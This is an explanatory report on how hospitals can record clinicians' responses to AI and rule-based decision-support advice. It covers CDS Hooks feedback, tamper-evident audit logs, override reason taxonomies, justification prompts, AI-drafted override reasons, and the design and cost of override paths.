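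Asking users to record their own answer before they see the tool's advice adds time to every case, and in an emergency that delay could harm the patient. Busy users may also enter a placeholder to get to the advice, which makes the data useless, or they may feel committed to the answer they have just recorded. The record also becomes riskier for professionals, because it will show every time they abandoned a correct first answer.

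Some tools can record a clinician's first judgement without asking for it. A drug alert that appears after a doctor has drafted an order can store the draft. Penda's AI Consult runs when a clinician leaves the diagnosis field, so the diagnosis as first typed is already there. The antibiotic tool has no such draft, since the doctors chose the full dose before the new result existed. With tools like this, a hospital could ask for a first judgement in a random sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty. That would estimate the tool's average influence with a fraction of the effort, though it wouldn't help anyone who later investigates a case outside the sample.

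### What a CDS Hooks message can carry

Many hospitals use one company's decision-support tool inside another company's record system, so part of the decision record has to travel between them. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health data, covers this in *CDS Hooks*. The record system calls the tool at a set point in the work, such as when a doctor signs an order. The tool returns its advice as one or more "cards", which the record system may display. Afterwards, the record system can send the tool a feedback message.

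That message contains the card's identifier, an outcome of either "accepted" or "overridden", the time of the user's action and the identifiers of any suggestions the user accepted. It can also contain a reason for an override, as a code, a comment or both. For the doctor in the antibiotic example, the outcome would be "overridden", with the time 08:44 and perhaps the comment "suspect mislabelled sample". This fairly summarises what she did with the advice but omits the repeat test.

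Other responses fare worse:

| What the doctor does | Feedback message | What the tool's developer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Never touches the card | None | Whether she saw it |
| Leaves it until after the ward round, then rejects it | None at first, then "overridden" | That she deliberately put it off |
| Accepts 500 mg, then changes the order to 750 mg | "Accepted" | The dose the patient received |
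| Dismisses the card and orders 750 mg herself | "Overridden" | That she went halfway |

The last two rows end in the same dose, yet the developer would count one as a success and the other as a failure.

HL7 explains that the system sends nothing about an ignored card partly because the user may still act on it later. This is sensible, but a developer then can't distinguish a card that a doctor ignored from one that the record system never displayed. The messages the system does send don't identify the user. The original request does, so a developer that has kept both can match them. But if a card stayed on the chart until the next shift and a colleague dismissed it, the match would give the wrong name.

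Developers can reduce one of these losses by putting each suggestion on its own card. Suppose the tool recommends both a lower dose and a repeat test. If both suggestions are on one card and the doctor accepts only the test, the outcome is "accepted", and the developer has to notice that the identifier for the dose suggestion is missing. With separate cards, the doctor could accept the test and override the dose suggestion with a reason.

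The two-value outcome looks likely to last. According to HL7's *Change Log*, version 1.0 dropped an earlier mechanism for reporting responses until developers had more experience with it, and version 2.0 added feedback and override reasons. The working draft of version 3.0, in HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, still allows only the same two outcomes. It allows extensions, so a hospital and a developer could agree on a code for "deferred", but other companies' software might not recognize it.

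HL7 describes feedback as information that helps a service improve, and it is optional for the tool, so these limits don't make the standard a bad one. But the messages are the wrong source for a hospital's decision records. The hospital's own record system shows who was logged in, what appeared on screen and which order the doctor signed.

### Two designs from 2026

*ClinGuard* and Decision2Care, the agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, record much more than a feedback message and focus on different problems.

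ClinGuard checks the actions an AI agent proposes when coordinating a patient's care, such as sending papers to a nursing facility. The payload of each record, which an auditor reads, covers the event that started the process, the data and rules consulted, the options rejected, the verdict, the approvals required and the action. The envelope, which proves the record authentic, holds identifiers, the time, the versions of the rules and software, a digital signature, and hashes of the data, the proposal, the critique and the action. An auditor who doubts part of the payload can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the envelope.

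In the worked example, the agent proposes to send the papers although a mandatory screening form is missing. The payload records the rule that failed and the verdict "revise". It also lists two facilities and the reasons against each. Nobody had verified that one could provide the care, and the other was outside the patient's insurance network. A case manager's approval is still pending.

The example identifies the patient's kidney data by a query for the most recent creatinine result and a hash of all the data retrieved. This would be a weakness in the antibiotic case, because an auditor who runs the query a day later may get a newer result. The hash will reveal the mismatch, but the old value can't be recovered from it, so the hospital must also store a copy of that value.

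Decision2Care works up emergency patients by querying a model that outputs only probabilities, either for each option on a list or for whether a statement is true. Fixed rules turn these probabilities into actions, such as ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. For each query, the system stores the patient data available at that point, the probabilities and the rule applied.

One Decision2Care record concerns an antibiotic order for a patient with appendicitis and a known allergy. The system's first two choices each included a drug that its allergy check flagged. The third passed that check and another for kidney function. A reviewer can follow all three attempts, and can also remove a piece of evidence and rerun the case in about two seconds. Across 546 past admissions, the system gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence in four. In each of the four, its confidence had jumped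 after a single imaging report arrived. When the researchers left that report out, the diagnosis was correct in three of them.

Decision2Care's steps would help a reviewer more than ClinGuard's list of rules and reason codes, because they show which evidence the answer depended on. But the model answered 233 questions per case on average, so most readers would need a summary of the steps at which the assessment changed. ClinGuard protects better against later editing, so a hospital could reasonably put Decision2Care's steps inside ClinGuard's payload.

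Neither design records much about the clinician. Decision2Care's logs of each step are about the agent. ClinGuard has fields for the role, status and time of each approval, but not for when the person saw or opened the proposal. Its bench tests didn't exercise the approval check, because none of the test proposals required approval, and no transaction reached authorisation.

ClinGuard also authorises nothing if it can't write to its ledger. That is a good rule for an agent that sends documents, but it would be dangerous for a doctor's urgent prescription, which should go through even if the record is written afterwards.

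### A hash chain with three entries

ClinGuard links its envelopes in a hash chain, as does the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed. A toy version of the chain calculates each entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the number in the new entry, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
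| 1. Tool recommends 500 mg | 3 × 0 + 500 = 500 | 15 |
| 2. Doctor keeps 1,000 mg | 3 × 15 + 1,000 = 1,045 | 75 |
| 3. Repeat creatinine is 82 | 3 × 75 + 82 = 307 | 16 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 so that the doctor appears to have followed the advice and given 500 mg. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 3 × 15 + 500 = 545, which leaves a remainder of 60. The stored hash is 75, so the auditor knows something has changed. If the forger replaces the 75 with 60, the hash in entry 3 no longer matches, because 3 × 60 + 82 = 262, which leaves a remainder of 68, but the stored hash is 16.

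The forger can still escape detection by replacing that hash too, or by deleting entry 3, so *ClinGuard* requires the institution to give the latest hash, here 16, to an outside witness at regular intervals. It also requires storage that nobody can overwrite and a read-only copy for the institution's overseers. The paper therefore claims tamper evidence, not absolute immutability.

Real hash functions work on the whole text of an entry, and their designers aim to make it practically impossible to find a second text with the same hash. In the toy version, finding one is easy because a dose of 1,097 mg also gives 75. Real chains are also quick to check, and ClinGuard's software verified 100,000 entries in about two-thirds of a second.

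Hashing cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the doctor had typed 100 mg by mistake, entry 2 would have had a hash of 48 and entry 3 a hash of 32, and the chain would have passed every check. It would also have passed if someone had invented a reason or used a colleague's login, or if the system had logged a recommendation as displayed while the screen was frozen.

### Accounts written afterwards

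A chain helps separate records made at the time from accounts written later. Suppose the doctor had been called to an emergency at 08:46 and explained her decision only at 17:00. By then she would have known that the repeat result was normal, and she might have remembered her suspicion as firmer than it was, without meaning to deceive anyone. If her note follows the laboratory's entry in the chain, a reader can see that she wrote it after the result was available.

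Late accounts are still worth having. They may mention a phone call to the laboratory that nobody had time to write down that morning, and a rule against them would encourage people to backdate entries. The record should instead store and display both when each event happened and when someone wrote about it.

The same distinction applies to the tool's explanations. If the hospital asks a language model at 17:00 why it recommended half the dose at 08:41, the reply is new text and needs to be labelled as such. Decision2Care's records need the same distinction. The probabilities that determined the agent's actions date from the work-up itself. For the published step-by-step diagnoses, the researchers separately asked the model about the evidence at each stage. Its answers are good evidence of how it assesses those data, but they didn't determine what the agent did next.

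Reconstructions from logs fall in between, because each line is recorded at the time but someone interprets it later. For *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, the researchers created simulated patients and triggered alerts for them. A doctor opened the alerts and clicked through the charts while a data manager searched the logs for the matching codes. The researchers recommend planning for the use of log data before a study begins. A hospital could do a similar exercise before it switches on a dosing tool by running the antibiotic case on a test patient, rejecting the advice, and checking whether a colleague who wasn't in the room can work out from the record what happened.

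## Recording why: reason codes, free text and what people write

Software could have filled in every field in the antibiotic record except the doctor's reason, because nothing in the chart mentioned a mislabelled tube. A rationale is the reason a user gives for a response, either as a code from a list or as free text. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found little literature on why hospitals ask for a rationale. The common aims they list can be summarised as making the user think again, informing the next reader and improving the tool.

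### What each purpose needs

A request for a reason that is meant to make the user think has to appear before the order is final and take some effort to answer. A blank box suits this better than a list, since anyone can click an item without having a reason. The quality of the text matters less. If the doctor in the antibiotic example started typing, looked at the earlier results again and changed her mind, the request would have worked even though she never finished the sentence.

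Whoever reads the record next depends on the free text. A colleague who takes over wouldn't learn from a code such as "benefit outweighs risk" that a repeat test is pending. Wright and colleagues add that a hospital pharmacist who can see the reason may not have to phone the prescriber.

Developers have to compare thousands of overrides, so they want codes with consistent meanings. Analysing overrides can expose faults, and *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* used it, among other methods, to find 68 malfunctioning alerts at 14 American sites. But codes only count the reasons that somebody anticipated.

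Free-text comments can reveal why people dismiss alerts, even when few people write them. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, ran a trial of rule-based alerts that encouraged clinicians to cut back diabetes drugs for older patients, and the alerts had no significant effect. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, looked for an explanation in the optional comments, which clinicians had left on only 764 of 66,634 alerts. In 308 of those comments, clinicians disagreed with the guideline, and in 203 they objected that the alert didn't fit their work, for example because it had reached the wrong person. These problems need different fixes, and they couldn't have been distinguished from a count of dismissals. Clinicians who comment may not be typical, so the comments are better evidence of what the problems were than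 of how common each was.

| Purpose | Suitable form | What would be enough in the antibiotic case |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user think | A blank box before the order is final | Any sentence, if writing it makes the doctor check the earlier results |
| Inform the next reader | One specific sentence beside the order | "Suspect mislabelled sample, repeat sent" |
| Improve the tool | A code, plus some free text | "Doubts the data", with the name of the test |

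Most systems use one box for all of this, and users may not know what it is for. In *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach*, one doctor testing alerts about genes and drugs was "not really sure what comment they want me to enter". The developers of an asthma tool described in *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* added a box to reassure clinicians that they were free to reject the advice. Sterner wording on a similar box would imply that they should not reject it.

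### The AHRQ taxonomy

Hospitals mostly write their own lists of reasons, which makes their data hard to compare. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has published a taxonomy meant to fix this. For the original version, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 from six health systems and software companies. They then sorted them into groups and revised the groups after interviews. The current version is in Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. It has six domains, divided into 28 subdomains:

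| Domain | Subdomains | Examples of options for users |
|---|---|---|
| The advice doesn't apply to the patient | 6 | "Already performed", "Previously tolerated" |
| The advice came in the wrong context | 4 | "Not my role", "Awaiting ____" |
| The user disagrees because of the evidence | 4 | "Outdated evidence", "Institutional policy" |
| The user is concerned about health outcomes | 4 | "Benefits outweigh risks", "Contraindication: ____" |
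| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | 4 | "Patient prefers alternative", "Religious beliefs" |
| The advice isn't convenient or feasible | 6 | "Unavailable locally", "Too expensive for patient" |

The subdomains have long, abstract names because Boxwala and colleagues wrote them for analysts. The 2025 report gives each one at least one short option that a user could click. "Side effect not seen in prior treatment" became "Previously tolerated", and "Wrong recipient" became "Not my role". Where an option has a blank, the developer fills it in before launch, so a doctor would see a finished option such as "Contraindication: GI bleeding". People interviewed about the options warned that patients may read them, so the wording mustn't insult anyone.

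Boxwala and colleagues did little testing of the options. They interviewed four people about the drafts, one as a clinician and none as a patient, and then took the revised options to their own expert group. Nobody had tried the options in a working hospital system. The 2025 report describes the subdomains as validated and mutually exclusive, but the 2024 report says the taxonomy had no formal validation.

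The antibiotic case casts doubt on "mutually exclusive", because the doctor could honestly pick an option from any of four domains:

- **"Awaiting lab results"** (wrong context), because she has sent a second sample.
- **"Ordered repeat creatinine"** (health outcomes), because the test reduces the risk of keeping the full dose.
- **"Disagree with recommendation"** (evidence), because she does.
- **"Not indicated"** (doesn't apply to the patient), because the patient's kidneys are probably fine. The 2024 report puts a real hospital's code, "Clinical info/calculation incorrect", in this subdomain.

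"Awaiting lab results" is the best choice, since the colleague at least learns what to wait for. But it would mislead the developer, who would find the override filed under bad timing and might decide to show the advice later in the day. None of the four options lets the user report that the number itself may be wrong. This is partly deliberate, as Boxwala and colleagues leave faults in a tool's data to a separate investigation. Yet the user may be the only person able to notice such a fault. Two of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied offered the code "Error in data", and a hospital with a dosing tool could add "Doubt the result: ____" to its list.

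Some detail would also never reach the analyst. HL7's *CDS Hooks* lets a tool send a list of override reasons but doesn't say which codes to use, and the taxonomy could supply them. Under the encoding that Boxwala and colleagues favour, the doctor would see "Awaiting repeat creatinine", but the analyst would receive only the code for the subdomain, which also covers waiting for a specialist's opinion.

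### What people enter

The largest dataset comes from two hospitals in Riyadh. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted more than 4.4 million rule-based drug alerts over 31 months. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Every alert was a soft stop, a warning that the user can override without anyone else's approval. To override one, a doctor had to choose from a menu and could then type a reason.

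In 37.7% of overrides, doctors chose the menu item "No Overridden Reason Selected". In another 43.4%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. Doctors typed something in 13,461 cases, about 0.3% of the total, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The menu was partly responsible for this, because it gave doctors few useful reasons to choose from. Its other items included "Physician Clinical Judgement", "Physician Addressed" and "Pharmacist Reviewed Allergy", which record who considered the alert but give no clinical reason for overriding it. The hospitals were also asking for about 4,500 reasons a day. Almost 80% of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several of these just by making up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths, which needs little explanation.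 When an alert did need explaining, some doctors gave a useful reason. One wrote that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, so the hospital had supplied all the prescriptions that day.

Wright and colleagues collected a year of drug-interaction alerts from ten American sites, which offered 177 override reasons in total. One site offered three and another offered 100. Where a reason was optional, prescribers gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides, depending on the site. Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because a site used one list for every kind of drug alert. Prescribers chose these irrelevant reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", almost 85,000 times, or in about 4% of the overrides that had a reason. This is probably only a small part of the careless choices, because a relevant reason picked at random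 looks the same as a sincere one.

The most common type of reason, at 40%, was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. Such promises were common in other studies too. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerned blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, the most frequent reason was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, prescribers gave the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 42.8% of the allergy alerts they overrode, although this wording refers to an interaction rather than an allergy.

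Recording a user's promise is useful only if somebody can check whether they kept it. At nine of Wright's ten sites, the prescriber had to leave the alert and order the monitoring separately, which is easy to forget. Some prescribers chose "defer to pharmacist", but the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist. The antibiotic record avoids both problems because it links the doctor's words "repeat sent" to a laboratory order.

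People write more when they know colleagues will see what they write. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) analysed 560 reasons from 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago. Rule-based alerts had flagged their orders for opioids, for risky drugs in older patients and for tests that older patients probably didn't need. Clinicians could cancel the order or write a reason that would appear in the visit report. If they left the box empty, the report would state that they had given no justification. They wrote something in 64% of cases, ranging from 76% for opioid alerts to 21% for alerts about tests.

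The reasons averaged 29 characters, and some were a single word, such as "anxiety" or "discussed". Three physicians rated each reason for clinical appropriateness and judged 65% of them uncertain. The physicians didn't see the patients' charts, so the ratings don't show that 65% of the decisions were doubtful. They do show that most of the reasons couldn't support the decision for a reader who has only the text.

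A good reason needn't be long. "Migraine unresponsive to triptans, nsaids" records which treatments have already failed in 41 characters. The antibiotic doctor's sentence is 68 characters, more than twice the Chicago average, and gives her evidence, her suspicion and what she did.

### A prompt that changed prescribing

The Chicago alerts were based on accountable justification, a method researchers had already tested in a trial. Meeker, Linder and colleagues reported the results in 2016 in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The 18-month trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Massachusetts and California. It concerned colds, acute bronchitis, influenza and similar infections, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics.

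*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the trial's protocol, describes the procedure. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses, an alert summarised the guideline. A clinician who still wanted to prescribe had to "check the box and write your reason for doing so". The box was blank, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. According to the alert, the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the record. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic didn't have to write anything. The alert didn't appear for patients with certain chronic illnesses, to whom the guideline might not apply.

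The researchers randomised whole practices to receive none, some or all of three measures: the justification prompt, a list of alternative treatments, and regular emails comparing clinicians with their best-performing peers. The share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. The estimated effect of the prompt was a reduction of 7.0 percentage points beyond the fall in the control practices (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A hospital that introduced the prompt without a control group might have credited it with the whole 18-point drop.

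A smaller pilot by Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no such effect. It randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to the same three measures. For the same kinds of infection, the odds of prescribing with the prompt were 0.98 times the odds without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them.

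The pilot is weak evidence against the prompt. Prescribing at the clinic fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of these visits, even among the four clinicians who received none of the three measures. They had all taken a course on the guidelines, knew that researchers were watching, and worked alongside colleagues who did get the prompt. By the trial year, clinicians without the prompt prescribed in only 5.9% of these visits, so a seven-point reduction was impossible. The larger trial reduced the problem of influence between colleagues by giving everyone in a practice the same measures and requiring each practice to have its own building. Its result deserves much more weight, although it comes from one trial on one kind of decision.

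### Why poor text can accompany a good result

The protocol gives several reasons to expect an effect, none of which depends on the quality of what clinicians write. Clinicians learn from the alert that their profession disapproves of the order. The notice about the patient's record makes them consider what a colleague would think. The prompt also makes not prescribing the default, because prescribing now takes extra work. Finally, people tend to regret a harmful action more than a harmful omission, and the alert turns the prescription into a deliberate act.

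Clinicians who change their minds after seeing the prompt cancel the order without typing a reason, so the only recorded reasons come from those who prescribe anyway. In the large trial, the prompt prevented roughly seven prescriptions per 100 visits, none of which had a written justification. An auditor who read only the recorded reasons could find nothing but "pt requests" and conclude that the prompt was useless.

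A prompt can also appear to reduce prescribing if clinicians avoid the alert by recording a diagnosis that justifies the antibiotic. The pilot compared the mix of diagnoses before and during the trial year and found no sign of this. Any hospital that uses such a prompt should make the same comparison.

This effect is desirable only if the advice is good. Antibiotics don't help against a cold, so pressure to follow the guideline mostly helps patients. But the doctor in the antibiotic example would face the same pressure when she was right and the tool was using an incorrect number. A learned model that is wrong in one case out of five would need a gentler prompt than a guideline that is almost always right. The prompt would also need to ask what the user knows instead of why they are disobeying.

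### The burden of writing reasons

If each override in the Riyadh hospitals had taken ten seconds to explain, doctors would have spent nearly 12,000 hours on explanations over the 31 months. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that AI tools add to this work because clinicians have to check a risk score, acknowledge it and record whether they agree, even when they have already reached their own view. Modi adds that following the advice can seem safer when departing from it takes extra documentation. The article is an opinion piece, but the Riyadh data show the effects of asking doctors for explanations too often.

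The simplest remedy, which Boxwala and colleagues recommend, is not to ask for a reason when nobody has a good use for the answers. Some of their interviewees suspected that users choose reasons more carefully if they believe someone will read them. Sometimes the chart already holds the answer. Several of the Chicago alerts about tests would never have appeared if the clinician had entered the patient's symptoms or history of cancer as a diagnosis instead of typing it into the free-text box afterwards.

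Some ways of changing behaviour don't require clinicians to write anything. In the large antibiotic trial, emails comparing clinicians with their peers reduced prescribing by an estimated 5.2 percentage points. These emails depend on measuring each clinician, which creates other problems.

For the remaining cases, a hospital could ask for a reason only when the stakes are high or the disagreement is large. The doctor who kept an antibiotic at twice the recommended dose, against advice labelled "high confidence", should write a sentence explaining why. The doctor who combines warfarin tablets shouldn't have to explain, and the hospital should fix the alert. With this approach, the hospital would stop learning why people dismiss minor alerts, which are often the ones that most need fixing, but it could ask about a small random sample of those dismissals.

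When the system does ask, a short list with one free line is a reasonable compromise. The code serves the developer and the line serves the next reader. For the dosing tool, the list might be:

- Doubt the result: creatinine
- Awaiting repeat creatinine
- Benefits of full dose outweigh risks
- Specialist recommendation
- Other

Everything on this list is relevant to a dose reduction, and the doctor could tick both of the first two items. Wright and colleagues recommend letting users take the promised precaution from within the alert. If ticking "Awaiting repeat creatinine" also placed the order, giving a reason would save the doctor a step instead of adding one. The free line should be optional for most items, because a compulsory box encourages filler such as "CCCC". Its label should make clear who will read the entry, for example "Anything the next doctor needs to know?"

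### Reasons drafted by AI

A language model could read the chart and write a fluent reason for the doctor, leaving her to click "accept". Whether it is still her reason depends on where its content came from.

Suppose the model can see all three kidney results and the new laboratory order. It might write, "Full dose continued pending repeat creatinine, as two earlier results were normal." The note is accurate and would tell the colleague what to wait for, but it omits the suspicion about the label because she hasn't told anyone about it. A draft written by the dosing tool from its own inputs would be worse, because the tool never read the earlier results.

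A model that lacks the real reason may supply a plausible one: "Severe infection; benefit of full-dose treatment outweighs risk of accumulation." This reads better than most of what the Chicago clinicians wrote, and a panel of physicians might well rate it appropriate. But the doctor kept the full dose because she didn't believe the number, not because she had weighed those risks. If she accepts the draft in a hurry, her colleague may continue the full dose even after a repeat test confirms that the kidneys are failing, since she appears to have allowed for that. The developer would count the override as a disagreement about risk and never learn that the tool needs the earlier results.

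A drafted reason is the doctor's own if she would have given the same reason when asked before she saw the draft, even if the draft words it better. If she first encounters the reason on the screen, she has only agreed to it. Her click looks the same in both cases, and automation bias makes it likely that some users will accept a reason they never had.

Whether to use drafts depends on which of the three purposes the recorded reason serves. A prompt meant to make people think relies partly on effort and on the discomfort of writing down a weak excuse. A draft removes the effort and makes a weak excuse sound respectable, so it could undo the effect that the antibiotic trial measured. A draft can help the next reader if the doctor supplies the facts. She might type "?wrong tube, rpt sent", and the model could expand this into a full sentence without adding any new facts.

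AI help is least risky when the purpose is to improve the tool. The doctor writes the reason in her own words, and a model later assigns it to one of the 28 subdomains. If the model picks the wrong one, the developer's statistics become slightly less accurate, but the patient's record still contains what the doctor wrote. She also doesn't have to choose among four options that each only partly fit.

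A hospital that lets a model draft override reasons should keep what the user typed, what the model proposed and what the user signed, each labelled. It can also use a simulation to test how closely clinicians read the drafts. Clinicians would tell a researcher why they disagreed with advice on an invented patient, override it, and then receive a draft that sometimes gave a different reason. The more of these wrong drafts they signed, the less the hospital could rely on signed drafts as a record of clinicians' reasons.

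## How a user can override a recommendation, and what it costs them

Before acting against a tool's advice, a user may have to give a reason, wait for a colleague's signature, persuade a manager, or enter the same decision again in another system. Each step stops some bad overrides and some good ones.

### Overrides and other responses

The antibiotic doctor overrode the tool because she decided to keep the full dose. Other responses may end in the same dose or a different one, and the software has to support each of them differently:

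| Response | In the antibiotic case | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override | She rejects the half dose and keeps the full one | A way to refuse that stays in force on the next shift |
| Ignore | She closes the message unread | Nothing, which is why it is so common |
| Modify | She orders 750 mg | A dose field she can edit |
| Defer | She leaves the decision until after the ward round | A reminder at a set time |
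| Escalate | She asks a kidney specialist to decide | A named person who receives the question |
| Appeal | The patient later contests the dose | Notice that a tool was involved, and someone with the power to change the decision |

If the software doesn't let a doctor defer a decision, she may have to reject advice she half believes just because she wants to wait an hour. She may also reject the advice if she can't escalate the case within the software, and then phone the specialist, whose opinion is never recorded.

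An appeal differs from an override because it comes from the person affected, usually after the decision has taken effect. That person has to know there is something to contest, and a patient who received half a dose of an antibiotic for a day may never find out. So a right of appeal can't make up for a poor override path, although it may catch some mistakes that get through.

### What happens if nobody decides

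*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose output people can override from systems in which certain actions can't go ahead until a person has decided. An override lets someone correct an error, while a required decision is meant to prevent the action from happening without human approval.

The difference matters in practice when everyone is busy. If the dosing tool could change prescriptions by itself and halved the dose unless a doctor objected within an hour, a patient whose doctor didn't respond would get half a dose. If it instead suspended the prescription until a doctor decided, the patient might get no antibiotic. The tool in the example only advises, so the full dose stands if nobody responds. None of these defaults is safe for every patient, so the designer of the override path has to choose which mistake to risk when a message goes unanswered.

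Seck's own design, Cognitive Core, handles institutional decisions such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay. It assigns each case to one of four tiers, and can later raise the tier but never lower it. Cases in the lower two tiers go through, though some are marked for a spot check. A case in the upper two stops until a reviewer approves or rejects it or the time limit runs out. The software blocks any step taken out of order, so nobody can approve a case that hasn't reached a reviewer.

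Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 insurance appeals. It got 10 right, while two simpler ways of using a language model got six and five. All of the simpler systems' wrong answers would have taken effect without warning a reviewer. Cognitive Core made no such silent errors, because it stopped the one case it got wrong. But 11 cases is a very small test, and a system that stopped every case would also make no silent errors, so the result has to be read alongside the number of correct answers Cognitive Core held up.

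Someone can also make a required decision without considering the case, because software that makes them press "approve" can't make sure that they opened the file.

### Five override paths

Designers can make an override easy or hard in several ways, and each has its own typical failure:

| Path | Error it prevents | Error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| One click | The user follows bad advice because refusing is too much trouble | The user dismisses good advice by reflex |
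| Reason required | The user refuses without having a reason | The user accepts bad advice to avoid the form, or enters filler |
| Second signature from a colleague | One person's slip goes unnoticed | Treatment waits, and each signer relies on the other |
| Supervisor's approval | Staff exceed their authority or depart from policy without anyone knowing | Staff keep their doubts to themselves, and someone who knows the case less well decides |
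| Block that only another department can release | A known dangerous action goes ahead because one user was sure of it | An exceptional patient waits, or staff find a way round the block |

One click and a required reason are soft stops. The other three are hard stops, which block the action until someone else or another process releases it. How much a hard stop delays the user depends largely on who can release it and how quickly they answer. A second signature might take the doctor in the antibiotic example two minutes on a full ward at 08:44, but it could take longer at three in the morning, when the only other doctor may be in the operating theatre.

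Requiring a second signature on an override is worth the delay only if the second person forms their own view. A pharmacist who sees the message "Reduce dose: high confidence" and a request to overrule it will probably side with the message. They are more likely to notice what the doctor noticed if they first see the three kidney results, two normal and one doubled.

A system can also require approval only for decisions in one direction. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group to the UK's data-protection regulator, describes a Home Office tool for reviewing the GPS tags of people on immigration bail. The tool recommended either keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker. A quality check could send a caseworker's decision back for amendment if they chose the handheld tracker, but led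 only to a feedback report if they kept the ankle tag. The tool never recommended ending the monitoring, and its forms had no template for doing so. During a period in 2023 when the Home Office used the tool in every quarterly review, monitoring ended in 0.9% of cases. Many of the people who stayed monitored may have met the criteria for a tag, but a caseworker who thought someone did not had no obvious way to end the monitoring. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, though Privacy International has a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

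### A trial that ended early

In 2010, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a very strict override path at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*). A rule-based alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding.

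The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the nearly hard stop or to a control group. They counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, an effect on prescribing that few other alerts have matched.

The trial nevertheless ended early, after about six months, because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for treatment they needed. Two received the antibiotic late and two received warfarin late.

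Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 50. Whether that was too many depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, but the trial's main measure counted orders rather than bleeds. Under that measure, it also counted as a success if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed and hadn't reordered it ten minutes later.

The result doesn't rule out hard stops, because some drug combinations are so dangerous that one delay in 50 would be acceptable. But the researchers found the delays because they were running a trial and looking for harm. A hospital that switched on the same alert and tracked only its override rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the delays.

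### A simple model of the cost

Hard stops make the burden of an override obvious. Smaller burdens can also matter, and a simple illustrative model, not based on data, shows when.

Suppose a user can only accept or reject a recommendation. A wrong decision costs the user L, whichever way they go wrong, and rejecting takes d more effort than accepting, measured in the same units. The user thinks that the advice has a chance p of being wrong. The average cost of each response is then:

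- Accept: p × L
- Reject: (1 − p) × L + d

Rejecting costs less only when p is greater than 1/2 + d/(2L). With no extra effort, the user rejects whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. Extra effort raises the threshold, and it does so most when the user has little at stake:

| Extra effort (d) | Cost of a wrong decision to the user (L) | Chance of error needed before the user rejects |
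|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0, so the user never rejects |

In the third row, a user who thinks the advice is 80% likely to be wrong has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4 from accepting it and 0.2 × 5 + 4 = 5 from rejecting it. The user therefore accepts the advice, even though they think it is probably wrong.

L is the loss that the user feels. It includes guilt, damage to their reputation and any trouble they get into, but harm to the patient or client counts only as far as the user cares about it or has to answer for it. The same form could therefore have little effect on a doctor who will see her patient again tomorrow and a large effect on a clerk who never learns what happened to the person in the file.

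The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If A is how bad it is to wrongly accept a recommendation and R is how bad it is to wrongly reject one, the threshold becomes (R + d)/(A + R). Suppose the antibiotic doctor considers an undertreated infection three times as bad as a few hours of drug build-up, so A is 30 and R is 10. With d at 4, her threshold is 14/40, or 0.35. She should keep the full dose if she thinks the chance that the tool is wrong is above 0.35, even if she thinks it is probably right.

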